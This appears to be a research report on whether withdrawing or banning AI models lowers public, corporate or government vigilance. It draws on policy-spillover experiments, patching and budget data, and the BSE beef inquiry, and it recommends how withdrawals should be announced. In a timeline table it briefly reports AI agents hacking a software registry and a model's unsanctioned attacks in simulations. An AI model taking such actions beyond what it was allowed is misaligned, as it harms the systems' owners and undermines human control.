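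*The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs* (Edelman, 1973) argues that symbols are most reassuring when people are anxious and can't easily tell whether a policy protects them. For example, consumers accept higher electricity prices from a public commission that they would resist from a private company acting alone. Laws against pollution reassured worried people even when it was unclear whether anyone would enforce them. By contrast, a neighborhood that asks for a traffic light can see whether it got one. Officials who offer symbolic reassurance aren't necessarily cynical, because they want reassurance too.

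AI bans seem to meet both conditions. Many people worry about AI, and they can't tell whether removing a model has made them safer. The European amendment that banned "nudification" apps also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which resembles Edelman's pattern of pairing a popular clause with a less visible concession. But the postponement might have passed without the ban, so this doesn't show that the ban made anyone less likely to object.

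Edelman's theory is hard to test because people may be quiet for other reasons. He acknowledged that they might be indifferent or think protest is futile. He also observed that politicians still won votes by promising to strengthen regulations, which suggests the existing ones hadn't fully satisfied the public.

### A green default and a carbon tax

Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) ran six online experiments to test the narrower claim that offering a mild policy reduces support for a stronger one. The mild policy was a *nudge*, which steers people without forcing them. Electricity companies would automatically sign customers up for renewable energy but let them opt out. The stronger policy was a carbon tax of $40 a ton.

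In the first experiment, 201 people imagined that they were policymakers. Half could adopt the tax or do nothing. The others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Support for the tax was 70% in the first group and 55% in the second, even though nobody had to give up the tax to get the nudge.

Some of the later experiments instead varied whether people considered the tax or the nudge first. The table compares support for the tax in two cases: when people considered it alone or before the nudge, and when the nudge was also on offer or came first.

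| Test | Tax alone or first | Nudge also offered or first |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat of the first experiment | 72% | 63% |
| Same repeat, with the tax's costs to consumers spelled out | 46% | 38% |
| Costly tax with the green energy nudge | 45% | 26% |
| Costly tax with an unrelated nudge about pensions | 44% | 44% |
| Change of order, general sample | 61% | 43% |
| Change of order, public policy graduates | 76% | 59% |
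| Change of order, final experiment | 70% | 60% |

Support fell in every test with the green nudge, although the drops in both repeats and in the final experiment were not statistically significant on their own. The unrelated pension nudge had no effect, so people weren't just reluctant to adopt two policies. A similar experiment on retirement found that offering the pension nudge first cut support for higher social security contributions from 59% to 41%. More than half of the public policy graduates had worked in jobs that influenced policy, and the effect also appeared when Hagmann and colleagues analyzed those people separately.

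Participants tended to rate the nudge as at least as effective as the carbon tax, although the tax would reduce emissions far more. In the final experiment, Hagmann and colleagues told one group how little the nudge would achieve. Support for the tax in that group was 72%, compared with 60% among people who considered the nudge first without this information. Support for the nudge was similar, at 79% with the information and 82% without it. Telling people that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes also raised support for the carbon tax, to 73%.

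A mistaken belief about the nudge probably isn't the whole explanation, because the nudge also reduced support for the tax among people who knew the tax was more effective. Hagmann and colleagues suggest that a painless option encourages people to hope they can avoid a painful one. That would explain why making the tax look cheaper also helped restore support for it.

### When people feel they have done enough

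People's own efforts can also reduce their support for government action. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan ran a national campaign to save electricity. About four years later, Seth Werfel surveyed people there for *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017). In the main survey of about 12,000 people, half filled in a checklist of the energy-saving steps they had taken. Those who did were about 13% less likely than the others to support a higher tax on carbon emissions (Kubota, *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts*, 2017). Some of the others read about the campaign but got no checklist (Scientific American, *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*).

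Werfel later gave the checklist to about 200 people who hadn't seen it the first time. Those who ticked the most boxes turned against government action the most. A checklist with one very easy step had no effect, which fits the idea that people have to feel they have made real progress. But people who ticked a box agreeing that recycling was important became about 15% less likely to support the tax, even though agreeing with a statement involves little real progress. Werfel also tested whether feeling morally good about themselves made people oppose government action, but the result was inconclusive.

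The experiment changed what people were thinking about when they answered, not how much electricity they had saved, so it can't show that saving energy turns people against a tax.

In *Moderating spillover*, Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021) repeated the checklist test with 3,182 people in the United States. The checklist reduced support for a carbon tax when the description emphasized the cost to households, but made no difference when the description put the cost on industry. In a second study, 1,599 people all read the household version. The tax was supported by 45% of those who got the checklist and 49.8% of those who did not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

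Combining their two studies, Sparkman and colleagues estimated that the checklist lowered support for the household version by about an eighth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). Hagmann and colleagues' combined estimate for the nudge was more than twice as large, at 0.30 standard deviations. The nudge might have a stronger effect because it is another policy aimed at the same problem, while the checklist only reminds people of what they already do.

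In the second study, the checklist instead raised support for the tax, to 57%, when people also wrote about how their actions related to their values, their identity and their views on how society should be. More than 85% of people in the first study said that both lifestyle changes and government policy were necessary, whether or not they had filled in the checklist.

Other studies also disagree. *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (Knook, Dorner and Stahlmann-Brown, 2022) found that reading about the importance of individual action reduced support for national climate policy in New Zealand. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* describes the 1,846 participants as owners of small rural properties. Three American surveys, summarized in the Institute for Public Relations' *Does personal climate change mitigation behavior influence collective behavior*, found that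 reminding people of their past actions made them feel they had done enough but didn't reduce their willingness to take collective action. The reminders raised support for a carbon tax paid by companies and didn't affect support for one paid by individuals.

Lacasse (2017), in *Can't Hurt, Might Help*, got closer to real behavior by asking a random group of people to adopt a new green habit for three weeks. The habit made them more likely to contact their senator about climate change and had little direct effect on their support for policies to cut emissions. With only 125 participants, the study could easily have missed a small drop in support.

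### The single-action bias

The psychologist Elke Weber, one of the researchers on the second checklist study, had earlier proposed that people stop looking for protection after taking one precaution. FA Magazine's *Climate Change Measures Are a Lot More Popular Than Americans Think* traces the idea to surveys of Illinois farmers that began in the late 1980s. Some farmers thought the government should deal with climate change, some planned to change how they farmed, and others preferred financial protection, but none considered that they might need several responses. Weber later called this the *single-action bias*. On this account, a precaution relieves the worry that led people to act, even if most of the danger remains.

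Hansen, Marx and Weber (2004) reported a similar pattern in Argentina, where farmers who could store grain were less likely to have irrigation or crop insurance. But farmers who have paid for storage may have less money for other protection, and storage reduces the total risk. A fair test would have to show that people gave up a second precaution that was still worth its cost, and choosing one response in a survey doesn't show that.

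Hagmann and colleagues' results count against a general version of the bias. About 86% of people supported the green energy nudge whether they decided on it before or after the tax. If adopting any one policy satisfied people, deciding on the tax first should have reduced that support. The bias may be limited to cases where the remaining option is expensive or unpleasant. It may also depend on why people acted. Sparkman and colleagues cite a 2014 review by Truelove, Carrico, Weber and colleagues for the view that people who act to relieve guilt or fear are more likely to stop there than people who act out of their values or sense of identity.

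England's plastic bag charge provides evidence from a real policy that people could see working. From October 2015, large stores had to charge five pence for each single-use bag. Thomas, Sautkina and colleagues (2019), in *The English Plastic Bag Charge Changed Behavior and Increased Support*, surveyed the same people a month before the charge began, a month after and six months after. According to Cardiff University, support for the charge in England rose from 52% to 60% and then 62%. People who became more supportive of the bag charge also tended to become more supportive of charges on plastic bottles and packaging.

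However, support also rose in Wales and Scotland, which already had bag charges. News coverage of the English charge could have influenced people there, or opinion on plastic could have been changing across Britain anyway. The University of Portsmouth's *Global Plastic Policy Reviews* also cautions that it is hard to prove the charge caused people to welcome other environmental measures. Even so, the public clearly still supported further action after the English charge began. Shoppers had found it easy to bring their own bags, which may have made similar charges seem less of a burden.

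### Would cooling the planet make people stop cutting emissions?

Climate researchers have long worried that people would care less about cutting emissions if they thought scientists could cool the planet artificially. The most discussed method is spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to block some sunlight. This would lower temperatures without removing the carbon dioxide that causes the warming, so it resembles a ban that reduces one danger and leaves its source in place.

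Learning about geoengineering doesn't seem to make most people less willing to support other climate measures. In a British survey experiment, Fairbrother (2016) found that a short introduction to geoengineering didn't change most people's willingness to pay taxes on polluting energy. Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016) gave more than 650 people in Germany a chance to spend real money on offsetting carbon emissions. Those who had learned about cooling the planet by injecting aerosols into the stratosphere spent more than those who hadn't, apparently because they saw the method as a threat.

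How a measure is described can matter, though. Raimi, Maki and colleagues (2019) found that Americans who read that such technology was a major solution worried less about climate change and became less supportive of cutting emissions. Support also fell when the text described the technology as disastrous, but was less likely to fall when the text called it a partial solution. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, similarly recommends presenting small green actions as steps toward the larger goal of limiting climate change.

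These experiments tested what people do after reading a few paragraphs, so they can't show what governments would do after decades of research, when officials might be under pressure from industries that want to keep burning fuel.

### Headlines without a warning

A ban could also weaken support for wider rules by making the remaining products look safe. The closest experimental evidence that people make this inference comes from warnings on false news. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed headlines to 5,271 people. When some of the false headlines carried a warning from fact-checkers, people believed those headlines less, but they rated the headlines without warnings as more accurate than people who saw no warnings did.

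In a second experiment, 1,568 people decided which headlines they would consider sharing. Those who saw no warnings would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. Those who saw warnings on only some false headlines would consider sharing 16.1% of the marked ones and 36.2% of the unmarked ones. At these rates, warnings would reduce the total sharing of false headlines only if fact-checkers marked at least 32% of them. This threshold is rough, because people who rarely see a warning may infer less from its absence.

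The problem disappeared when some true headlines also carried a "true" label. People would then have shared only 26.9% of the unmarked false headlines. They could now tell that nobody had checked the unmarked headlines, instead of assuming that those headlines had passed.

The effect doesn't always appear. *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2020) found that warnings on some headlines didn't change how accurate people thought unmarked headlines were.

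Labeling AI-generated images can also make people too trusting of claims shown with unlabeled images. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 1,300 people in the United States and the European Union for *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*. False claims seemed less believable when the AI images shown with them were labeled. But when AI images carried labels, people were more likely to believe false claims shown with human-made images. Some apparently took the lack of a label as a sign that the claim was true, although the labels were only meant to show how an image had been made. True claims also seemed less believable when shown with a labeled AI image.

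### From a carbon tax to a model ban

Participants saw marked and unmarked headlines side by side, but people who read about one banned model may not think about other models at all. Those who do seem just as tempted to infer that the other models were examined and found safe, and governments rarely publish a list of the models they haven't examined.

Rules for AI companies would also impose most of their direct costs on the companies, so the industry version of the carbon tax is a better guide than the household version, and the checklist didn't reduce support for the industry tax. Voters who read about a ban also have less reason to feel that they have done their share, because they haven't made any effort themselves. The green energy nudge is a closer match, because the government also does it for people at little cost to them. If opponents of an AI bill persuaded voters that it would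 make their favorite tools slower or more expensive, the nudge results would become more relevant.

For a ban to reduce support for a bill, people would also have to see both as addressing the same problem. The pension nudge didn't reduce support for the carbon tax, so a ban on DeepSeek over data privacy shouldn't reduce support for rules about hacking. But voters who think of "AI risk" as a single problem might see any ban as progress on all of it.

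Unlike a green energy default, a ban is also a sign that something was dangerous. People who hear about one could demand broader rules, much as the Germans who heard about artificial cooling spent more on offsets. To test whether a ban raises or lowers support for further measures, researchers could adapt Hagmann and colleagues' design by offering one group a bill on outside testing and another group the same bill along with a ban on one named model. A third group could be offered both and told how little the ban covers.

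Even a small drop in support could matter if a vote is close. If 52% of voters favored an AI bill in a referendum, a drop of five percentage points, about as large as in the second American checklist study, would defeat it, and the bill would provide no protection. By contrast, a hospital that patches slightly less often keeps most of its protection. Most AI laws don't go to a referendum, though, and legislators may care more about a few determined groups than about a small change in the polls.

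## Did defenses relax after AI models were withheld or banned?

No published evidence clearly shows that people took less care because a developer withheld an AI model or a government banned one. After Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos in April 2026, most visible changes were toward more care. This doesn't prove withdrawals make people more careful, because alarming news about what AI could do came out in the same months, and nobody seems to have separated the two effects.

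### How fast organizations patched

An organization that relaxed after a withdrawal would take longer to install equally urgent fixes. On June 10, CISA ordered American federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws faster, within three days. It had previously allowed mostly 14 to 21 days for flaws that attackers were already exploiting, according to *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese site iThome. *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) reports that hackers' use of AI was part of the reason for the change, and that many experts were worried about models like Mythos.

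CISA acted with similar urgency a month after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. On Tuesday, October 27, DiMolfetta (2026) reported its order in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*. PHP is a programming language that runs roughly 70% of websites. CISA had clearly not relaxed, but the deadline doesn't show whether agency staff had. They could have felt reassured by the cancellation and still fixed PHP by Thursday.

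Security consultants interviewed for *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026) said that many businesses mobilized as soon as Anthropic described Mythos on April 7. Jason Lewkowicz of Accenture estimated that about 80% of his early conversations with clients were about patching faster, and that by October about 80% were about rethinking the whole approach, including which flaws to fix first. Kathryn Hall of Optiv said that boards were now listening, although progress varied widely between organizations. These consultants sell security services, so they have a reason to describe their customers as busy and worried.

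The change that Lewkowicz describes could look like relaxation in the data. Suppose a hospital that used to fix every serious flaw within two weeks now fixes flaws on internet-facing servers the same night and leaves those on well-shielded servers for two months. Its average delay may go up even though it has become safer.

Several reports on patching came out soon after OpenAI's cancellation, and their figures look bad:

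- Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, gives a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to exploit and 107 days for others.
- Zorz (2026), in *EU cyber scores look healthy*, reports that 45% of the IT service providers in a European survey took over three months to patch critical systems.
- Zorz (2026), in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, covers 1,293 firms, where 86–97% of the serious flaws still open had been open for more than 90 days.

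None of this shows that anyone slowed down after September. Moody's published its report in October but used data from February, before Anthropic restricted Mythos. Its figures are a useful baseline, but Moody's warns that patching times may have changed since. The European figure is a single percentage, so it can't show whether the providers were getting faster or slower.

The figure for the 1,293 firms is also easy to misread, because flaws that a firm fixes quickly drop out of the count. If a firm found ten serious flaws a week, fixed nine of them within a week and never fixed the tenth, about 87% of its open flaws would be more than 90 days old after three years.

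Slower patching could also result from a larger number of updates, even if teams haven't relaxed. Poireault notes that Microsoft set a new record for security updates in three monthly releases in a row. A team that installs twice as many fixes is working harder, even if it installs each one a little later than before.

### What security chiefs planned and spent

A hospital that thought the danger had passed might also cut its security budget. Muncaster (2026), in *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline*, describes a survey of 500 American security executives that the research firm IANS published two weeks before OpenAI's cancellation. The median budget hadn't grown, and 55% of the executives had kept theirs flat or cut it.

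The survey attributes the flat or shrinking budgets to the economy, and a majority had reported them the year before as well, which suggests that complacency after the Mythos restriction was not the cause. Money also seems to explain who spent more. 71% of companies backed by venture capital raised their security budgets, compared with 52% of publicly traded companies.

Zhang and Colby (2026) surveyed 100 security chiefs at companies with more than 1,000 employees for *The New Security Agenda*, published on October 28. Of these, 87% expected to spend more, mainly because of attacks that use AI and their companies' own growing use of it. Only 4% expected to cut security staff.

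Comparing these surveys doesn't show that OpenAI's cancellation frightened companies into spending, because IANS asked about budgets for 2026, while Zhang and Colby asked a different and much smaller sample about plans for 2027. Zhang and Colby also write for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies.

Security chiefs already expected to spend more before April. In a March survey of 302 security chiefs by BCG and GLG, respondents expected AI to raise security spending for another year or two before budgets returned to normal. In January, 42% of organizations in a Cloud Security Alliance survey planned to invest more in tools that protect software while it runs. The plans in Zhang and Colby's survey may just continue this earlier trend.

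The restriction on Mythos doesn't seem to have reassured security professionals about the danger. The security firm CybaVerse surveyed 141 of them at a London trade fair in June, two months after the restriction. Greenberg's *9 in 10 Cyber Leader Think Mythos Will Increase Cyber Risk* reports that about nine in ten thought systems like Mythos would increase the risk. According to ITPro, 86% expected attackers to find and exploit flaws faster, which would mean more patching. More than two-thirds said their employer lacked the budget for the extra work.

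Given the last answer, any of these employers later found to have patched late may have been as frightened as everyone else but unable to pay for the overtime. The percentages are likely too high, because CybaVerse sells security services and people who attend a security fair are probably more worried than most. Anthropic had also released Claude Fable 5, or was about to, when the survey took place, so some of the 141 respondents may have been reacting to the release of a similar model rather than to the restriction.

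### The November outages

In November 2026, technology failures disrupted Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA) within about a week. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) explain in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that organizations were rushing to patch flaws found by AI, and that this rush can itself cause failures. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such patching. The administration said there was "zero" sign that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them.

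The NSA was patching in a hurry six weeks after OpenAI's cancellation, which suggests it had not relaxed its defenses. But it is only one agency, and an unusually well-informed one. The other outages had various causes, some unrelated to security fixes.

The outages could also make organizations slower to install security fixes. In *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026), former security officials warn that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime. If a hospital responds by testing each fix for an extra three days, the delay will look like relaxed security in the data. But the hospital would be weighing the risk of an attack against the risk of a failed update, and either can take down its patient records.

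### Staff and users under bans

A ban could make staff careless. They might assume that any chatbot their employer hasn't banned is safe for confidential documents, or they might stop checking answers from the tools they can still use. Researchers have mostly measured a different behavior, getting around the ban.

The best study of a national AI ban is Kreitmeir and Raschky's study of Italy's 2023 block of ChatGPT. They used Google searches and traffic on Tor, a network that hides users' locations, to track the rise in tools to bypass the block. They also followed more than 8,000 professional programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered.

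The programmers seem to have missed ChatGPT and either evaded the ban or switched to another tool, as patients switched from Vioxx to another painkiller. The data don't show whether Italians became less careful about what they typed into a chatbot. The regulator was concerned about privacy, and getting around the block did nothing to protect it. But people who evaded the ban may have understood that and decided the tool was worth the risk.

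Workplace surveys regularly find that many employees use AI tools their employer hasn't approved, and that some of them enter confidential information. These surveys rarely cover the same workplace before and after a ban. Staff may have used the tools just as freely before the ban, in which case it did little more than make their existing use unapproved. Surveys could also undercount unapproved use in workplaces that ban AI, because people may be unwilling to admit to breaking a rule.

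A better study would examine how people use the tools a ban doesn't cover. In June 2026, for example, The Verge reported that Microsoft had limited its employees' use of Claude Fable 5 because of concerns about how long data would be kept. If employees then pasted more sensitive material into other chatbots than before, that would be implied safety if they assumed those chatbots had passed an inspection, and substitution if they did it because they still had work to finish. Company records could show the change, but researchers would have to ask employees the reason for it.

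### The public

Americans' concern about AI stayed about the same after several states barred DeepSeek from government systems and OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users. In August 2024, before these events, 51% told the Pew Research Center that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and in June 2025, 50% did. If withdrawals reassured the public, this share should have fallen noticeably.

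An earlier pair of polls shows how little such comparisons can establish. The share of Americans who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, a period that includes Italy's ban. That increase can't be attributed to the ban, because ChatGPT had become famous in the meantime. Likewise, other worrying news could have hidden a fall in concern of two or three points after the DeepSeek bans.

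For 2026, the useful comparison would be two identically worded polls taken just before and just after September 28, but no such pair seems to exist. Jackson reports that some users responded to OpenAI's delay by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. They apparently still wanted the best model they could get, but that doesn't show that they felt safer.

Experiments on certification come closer to testing whether official action makes people trust AI. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) surveyed 302 people and found that a label from an independent auditor raised both their trust in AI systems and willingness to use them. The effect was stronger when the stakes were high, as in medical diagnosis. *In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski et al., 2024) found no general effect of trust seals, but people who trusted the organization behind the seal trusted the AI more.

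These studies suggest that official approval can make people more willing to use AI, at least when they trust whoever gave the approval. But using a well-tested system more isn't a mistake, and the experiments didn't follow people long enough to see whether they stopped checking its answers. A ban is a weaker basis for trust than a label, because nobody has vouched for the models that remain. A more direct experiment would show people a news story about a banned model, have them work with a different model that makes occasional errors, and measure how many of those errors they catch.

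### Governments

A government that relaxed its defenses might drop a bill, postpone an inspection or accept a promise instead of a planned rule. The American government accepted promises in September 2026, but it had even less in place before then. On September 29, the day after OpenAI's cancellation, companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. By early December, six of them had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors before the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

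The cancellation can't have caused the accord in a single day. It could have made the later deadlines stricter or looser, but no public evidence shows that it did. The accord might also have kept Congress from passing a law. That would be an example of Edelman's symbolic reassurance, but the accord would have caused it, not the cancellation.

Proposals for much stricter rules also continued after the cancellation. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI. In November, Casar was calling for the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, as Reason reports in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). But a bill's supporters would probably be the least likely to relax, so the number of undecided legislators who lost interest would be a better measure.

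The European Union postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in an amendment that took effect in July 2026, three months after Anthropic restricted Mythos. The European Commission had already proposed the delay in November 2025, so the restriction did not prompt the proposal.

Experts who commented on OpenAI's cancellation asked for more oversight. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford called the decision great news but said that such choices shouldn't depend on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield wanted governments to write enforceable rules, and complained that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, "the less change we see". Jackson argued that governments should assess models before release. These experts already knew a good deal about AI, so a minister or voter who saw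 only the headline might have reacted differently.

### Developers

A developer could relax its defenses by testing its next model less thoroughly, or by rushing to take customers from a company that had held a model back. Jackson feared such a rush, because Anthropic might want to exploit OpenAI's delay, and Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, which were behind, had strong incentives to ignore safety concerns and release their latest models.

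In the first visible move by a rival, Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon two days after the cancellation. Anthropic launched its next major model, Claude Fable 5.2, on November 9, six weeks after the cancellation and eight days before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. That timing doesn't show whether Anthropic hurried. It had released Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 after that, so another version in November wouldn't have been surprising. To show that Anthropic sped up, researchers would need the release date it had planned before the September 28 cancellation or a record of tests it had cut short.

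OpenAI had slowed some of its work before the cancellation. Jackson mentions earlier decisions to pause development over similar concerns, and The Guardian had reported a halt in training on September 27. But OpenAI kept releasing products at nearly the same pace. Gangwar writes that it had been launching models at "breakneck speed", with GPT-6 Sol and Luna released only a week before the cancellation. GPT-6.1 Sol came out the day after.

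A company can withhold its most worrying model and still release its other models on schedule. The mixed results for GPT-6.2 Astra don't establish whether the company also became less careful with those other models, because a developer can get a worse result on a hard problem without having tried less.

### Everything else that happened

The main difficulty in all five groups is that the withdrawals coincided with other news. *Established enterprise patching models dead in the water, says report* (Scroxton, 2026) describes a sharp rise in the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that began before Mythos, so organizations had a reason to patch faster in April whatever Anthropic did. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports the security firm Rapid7's finding that attackers took an average of three days or less to exploit serious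 flaws in the third quarter of 2026. AI appeared in only 8% of the incidents Rapid7 tracked, so most of the pressure on defenders would have remained even if every dangerous model had disappeared.

The weeks around OpenAI's cancellation were even more crowded.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Likely effect on patching |
|---|---|---|
| September 14 | News that OpenAI agents had hacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software | Faster |
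| September 28 | OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | Slower if it reassures people, faster if it alarms them |
| September 28 | UK AI Security Institute reports GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks in simulations | Faster |
| September 30 | Google restricts Gemini 4 Argon | Slower or faster, as with OpenAI |
| Mid-October | Microsoft's monthly update covers a record 1,400 or more flaws | Slower, because there is more to install |
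| Late October | Attackers exploit the PHP flaws | Faster for PHP, perhaps slower for everything else |
| November 11–17 | Outages, some linked to updates | Slower, because of fear of failed updates |
| November 17 | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra | Faster |

Suppose the attacks by AI agents led hospitals to patch five days sooner on average, while the cancellation led them to patch two days later. Somebody who compared August with October would see an improvement of three days and conclude that the cancellation had done no harm, even though it had delayed patching by two days. They could just as easily blame the cancellation for a delay it didn't cause. If October's record update overwhelmed the hospitals' staff, the average delay could rise even though the cancellation had frightened everyone.

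### A test with patching records

To separate a withdrawal from everything else, researchers could compare firms that were exposed to the news with similar firms that weren't. Suppose one security newsletter covers a withdrawal prominently and another doesn't mention it. Both sets of subscribers live through the same attacks, updates and outages, so the difference between them should mostly reflect the withdrawal:

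effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before)

The outcome could be the share of urgent fixes that a firm installs within 14 days of their release. These figures are invented:

| Firms | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed to the news | 40% | 46% | +6 points |
| Not exposed | 40% | 50% | +10 points |

Both groups got faster, but the exposed firms ended up four percentage points below where they would probably have been without the news. A before-and-after comparison of the exposed firms alone would have shown only that they improved.

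A 14-day limit is better here than an average delay because firms patch slowly. With median delays of around three months, half of the flaws would still be open when the study ended. The limit also allows for a short window. For OpenAI's cancellation, researchers could use only the fixes released between September 28 and October 27, because the outages began on November 11 and each fix needed a full 14 days before then. They should also leave out federal agencies, which would have been speeding up their patching throughout the study because CISA's directive gave them 180 days, until December 7, to adopt the new deadlines in full.

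The comparison assumes that the two groups followed the same trend before the withdrawal, which researchers could check with several months of earlier records. Readers of one newsletter might still differ from readers of another. For instance, they might work for larger companies that also bought better tools during the same fall. A publisher could solve this by sending the story to a random half of its subscribers.

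It is harder to keep news of a withdrawal from reaching the "unexposed" firms. Newspapers around the world covered OpenAI's cancellation, so many of these firms would have heard of it anyway, and the measured effect would be smaller than the true one. The test would work better for a withdrawal that got little general coverage, but those withdrawals are also the least likely to change anyone's behavior.

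### A test with a survey

An experiment avoids the problem of many events happening close together, because all the groups have lived through the same events and differ only in what the researchers show them. Each participant could read about a hospital with an urgent fix to install and decide whether to interrupt clinical work that night to install it.

The first of three groups would read nothing about AI models. The second would read that a developer had found a new model dangerous and was still deciding whether to release it. The third would read the same story, except that the developer had cancelled the release. News of a withdrawal contains both a warning and a reassurance, so comparing the third group with the second would show what the cancellation adds once people know about the danger. Comparing the third group with the first would show the overall effect of the news.

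The groups need to be large. Suppose 60% of people would install the fix that night after reading the second story, and researchers want to detect a fall to 55% after the third. By convention, they accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of finding this one if it exists (80% *power*). The number of people in each group is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45] ÷ (0.60 − 0.55)²

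or about 1,530. The first two numbers come from the 5% and 80% targets. The terms in square brackets measure how much answers vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the difference. Because of that square, detecting a fall twice as large, to 50%, takes only about 385 people per group.

Three groups of 1,530 make 4,590 people. Researchers could recruit that many members of the public and ask about their own precautions instead, such as whether to let an AI agent read their email. Recruiting that many security staff would be much harder. IANS surveyed 500 executives, and if researchers split a sample of that size evenly between two groups, the smallest fall they could reliably detect would be from 60% to about 48%. They would usually miss a smaller effect, and people might then wrongly conclude that withdrawals don't make security teams relax.

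Asking each participant to make several decisions would help, though ten answers from one person contain less information than one answer from each of ten people. Researchers would also need to check that participants believed the story, since many security staff will remember what OpenAI really did in September. Using an invented developer would avoid that problem.

The answers would still be about an imaginary hospital. Like the shoppers in the 2007 toy scare, security staff may not do what they say. They could tell a researcher that they would patch the same night, but then patch days later.

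## How should a withdrawal be announced to avoid false reassurance?

A developer that withdraws a model should tell people which danger it has removed, which dangers remain and which precautions to keep. If it mentions only the removed danger, as the British government did with beef, it can weaken the precautions that people still depend on.

### Safe beef, on one condition

British vets identified BSE, or mad cow disease, in 1986, when nobody knew whether people could catch it from beef. In 1989, an expert committee led by the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood judged the risk to be remote, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if that judgment was wrong. Later that year, the government banned the parts of the cow most likely to carry the infection, such as the brain and spinal cord, from human food.

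Ministers and officials then spent years telling the public that beef was safe. Sir Donald Acheson, the chief medical officer, made one such statement in 1990. A public inquiry led by Lord Phillips reported in 2000 that Acheson had considered beef safe only because slaughterhouses were removing the risky parts, but hadn't explained this. The inquiry found that his statement was "likely to give false reassurance" about whether people could catch BSE, according to the Telegraph. It also criticized Acheson's successor, Sir Kenneth Calman, for statements in 1993 and 1995.

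The safety of beef depended on the workers who cut out the spinal cords, and they heard the same assurances as everyone else. The inquiry concluded that the widespread belief that BSE didn't threaten people had made the authorities and the industry less rigorous about the precautions. When government vets visited slaughterhouses unannounced in 1995, they found faults in how nearly half handled the banned parts.

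A belief that officials encouraged therefore seems to have weakened a defense that other people ran, and the worry is that AI withdrawals could do the same. But the BSE example is a historical judgment with no comparison group, and slaughterhouses could also save time and money by being careless, whatever they thought about the disease.

In March 1996, the government announced that BSE had probably spread to people. By the time of the inquiry's report, the human form of the disease had probably killed 80 people, and BSE had cost taxpayers more than £5 billion, according to The Telegraph. The reassurance didn't cause all of this, because many of the victims had probably eaten infected meat before the 1989 ban, and much of the money went on compensation and aid to the beef industry.

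The campaign also reduced public trust in the government. The inquiry found that officials had believed what they said, but that people felt betrayed in 1996. Officials had feared causing an overreaction, so they took what the inquiry called "an approach whose object was sedation".

### What belongs in the announcement

Acheson left out the condition that made beef safe. A developer can leave out even more, because the news that one model is gone gives people no information about the models they still face. A sound announcement would cover seven things:

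1. what the developer removed, and why
2. which danger has gone, and for whom
3. which danger remains, and in which available models
4. who should keep or add which defense
5. what the developer doesn't know
6. what would permit a return
7. when the next update will come

In its guidelines on recall letters, the US Food and Drug Administration asks companies to identify the product exactly, explain the hazard briefly, give specific instructions, and leave out promotional material and anything else that could distract from the message. This advice is based on long experience rather than experiments. Exact names matter for AI too, since "GPT-6.1" could mean either the cancelled Astra or the Sol model that went on sale.

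The second and third items have the best experimental support. In *Women's understanding of a "normal smear test result"* (2001), Marteau, Senior and Sasieni gave women different explanations of a normal cervical screening result. More women understood that some risk remained when the explanation said the result meant a low risk of cancer. That experiment measured understanding, not behavior. Hagmann and colleagues' work on the green energy nudge came closer to measuring behavior. It found that people who learned how little the nudge would achieve were more likely to support the carbon tax as well.

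It also helps if people can check which products are still dangerous. In November 2018, during a food poisoning outbreak, US health authorities told people to throw away all romaine lettuce. Six days later, they had traced the problem to parts of California and cleared lettuce from elsewhere, and growers agreed to label their lettuce with its harvest region. Without the labels, shoppers couldn't have told which lettuce the narrower warning covered. Similarly, if an announcement says a fault affects "some agentic systems", users can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

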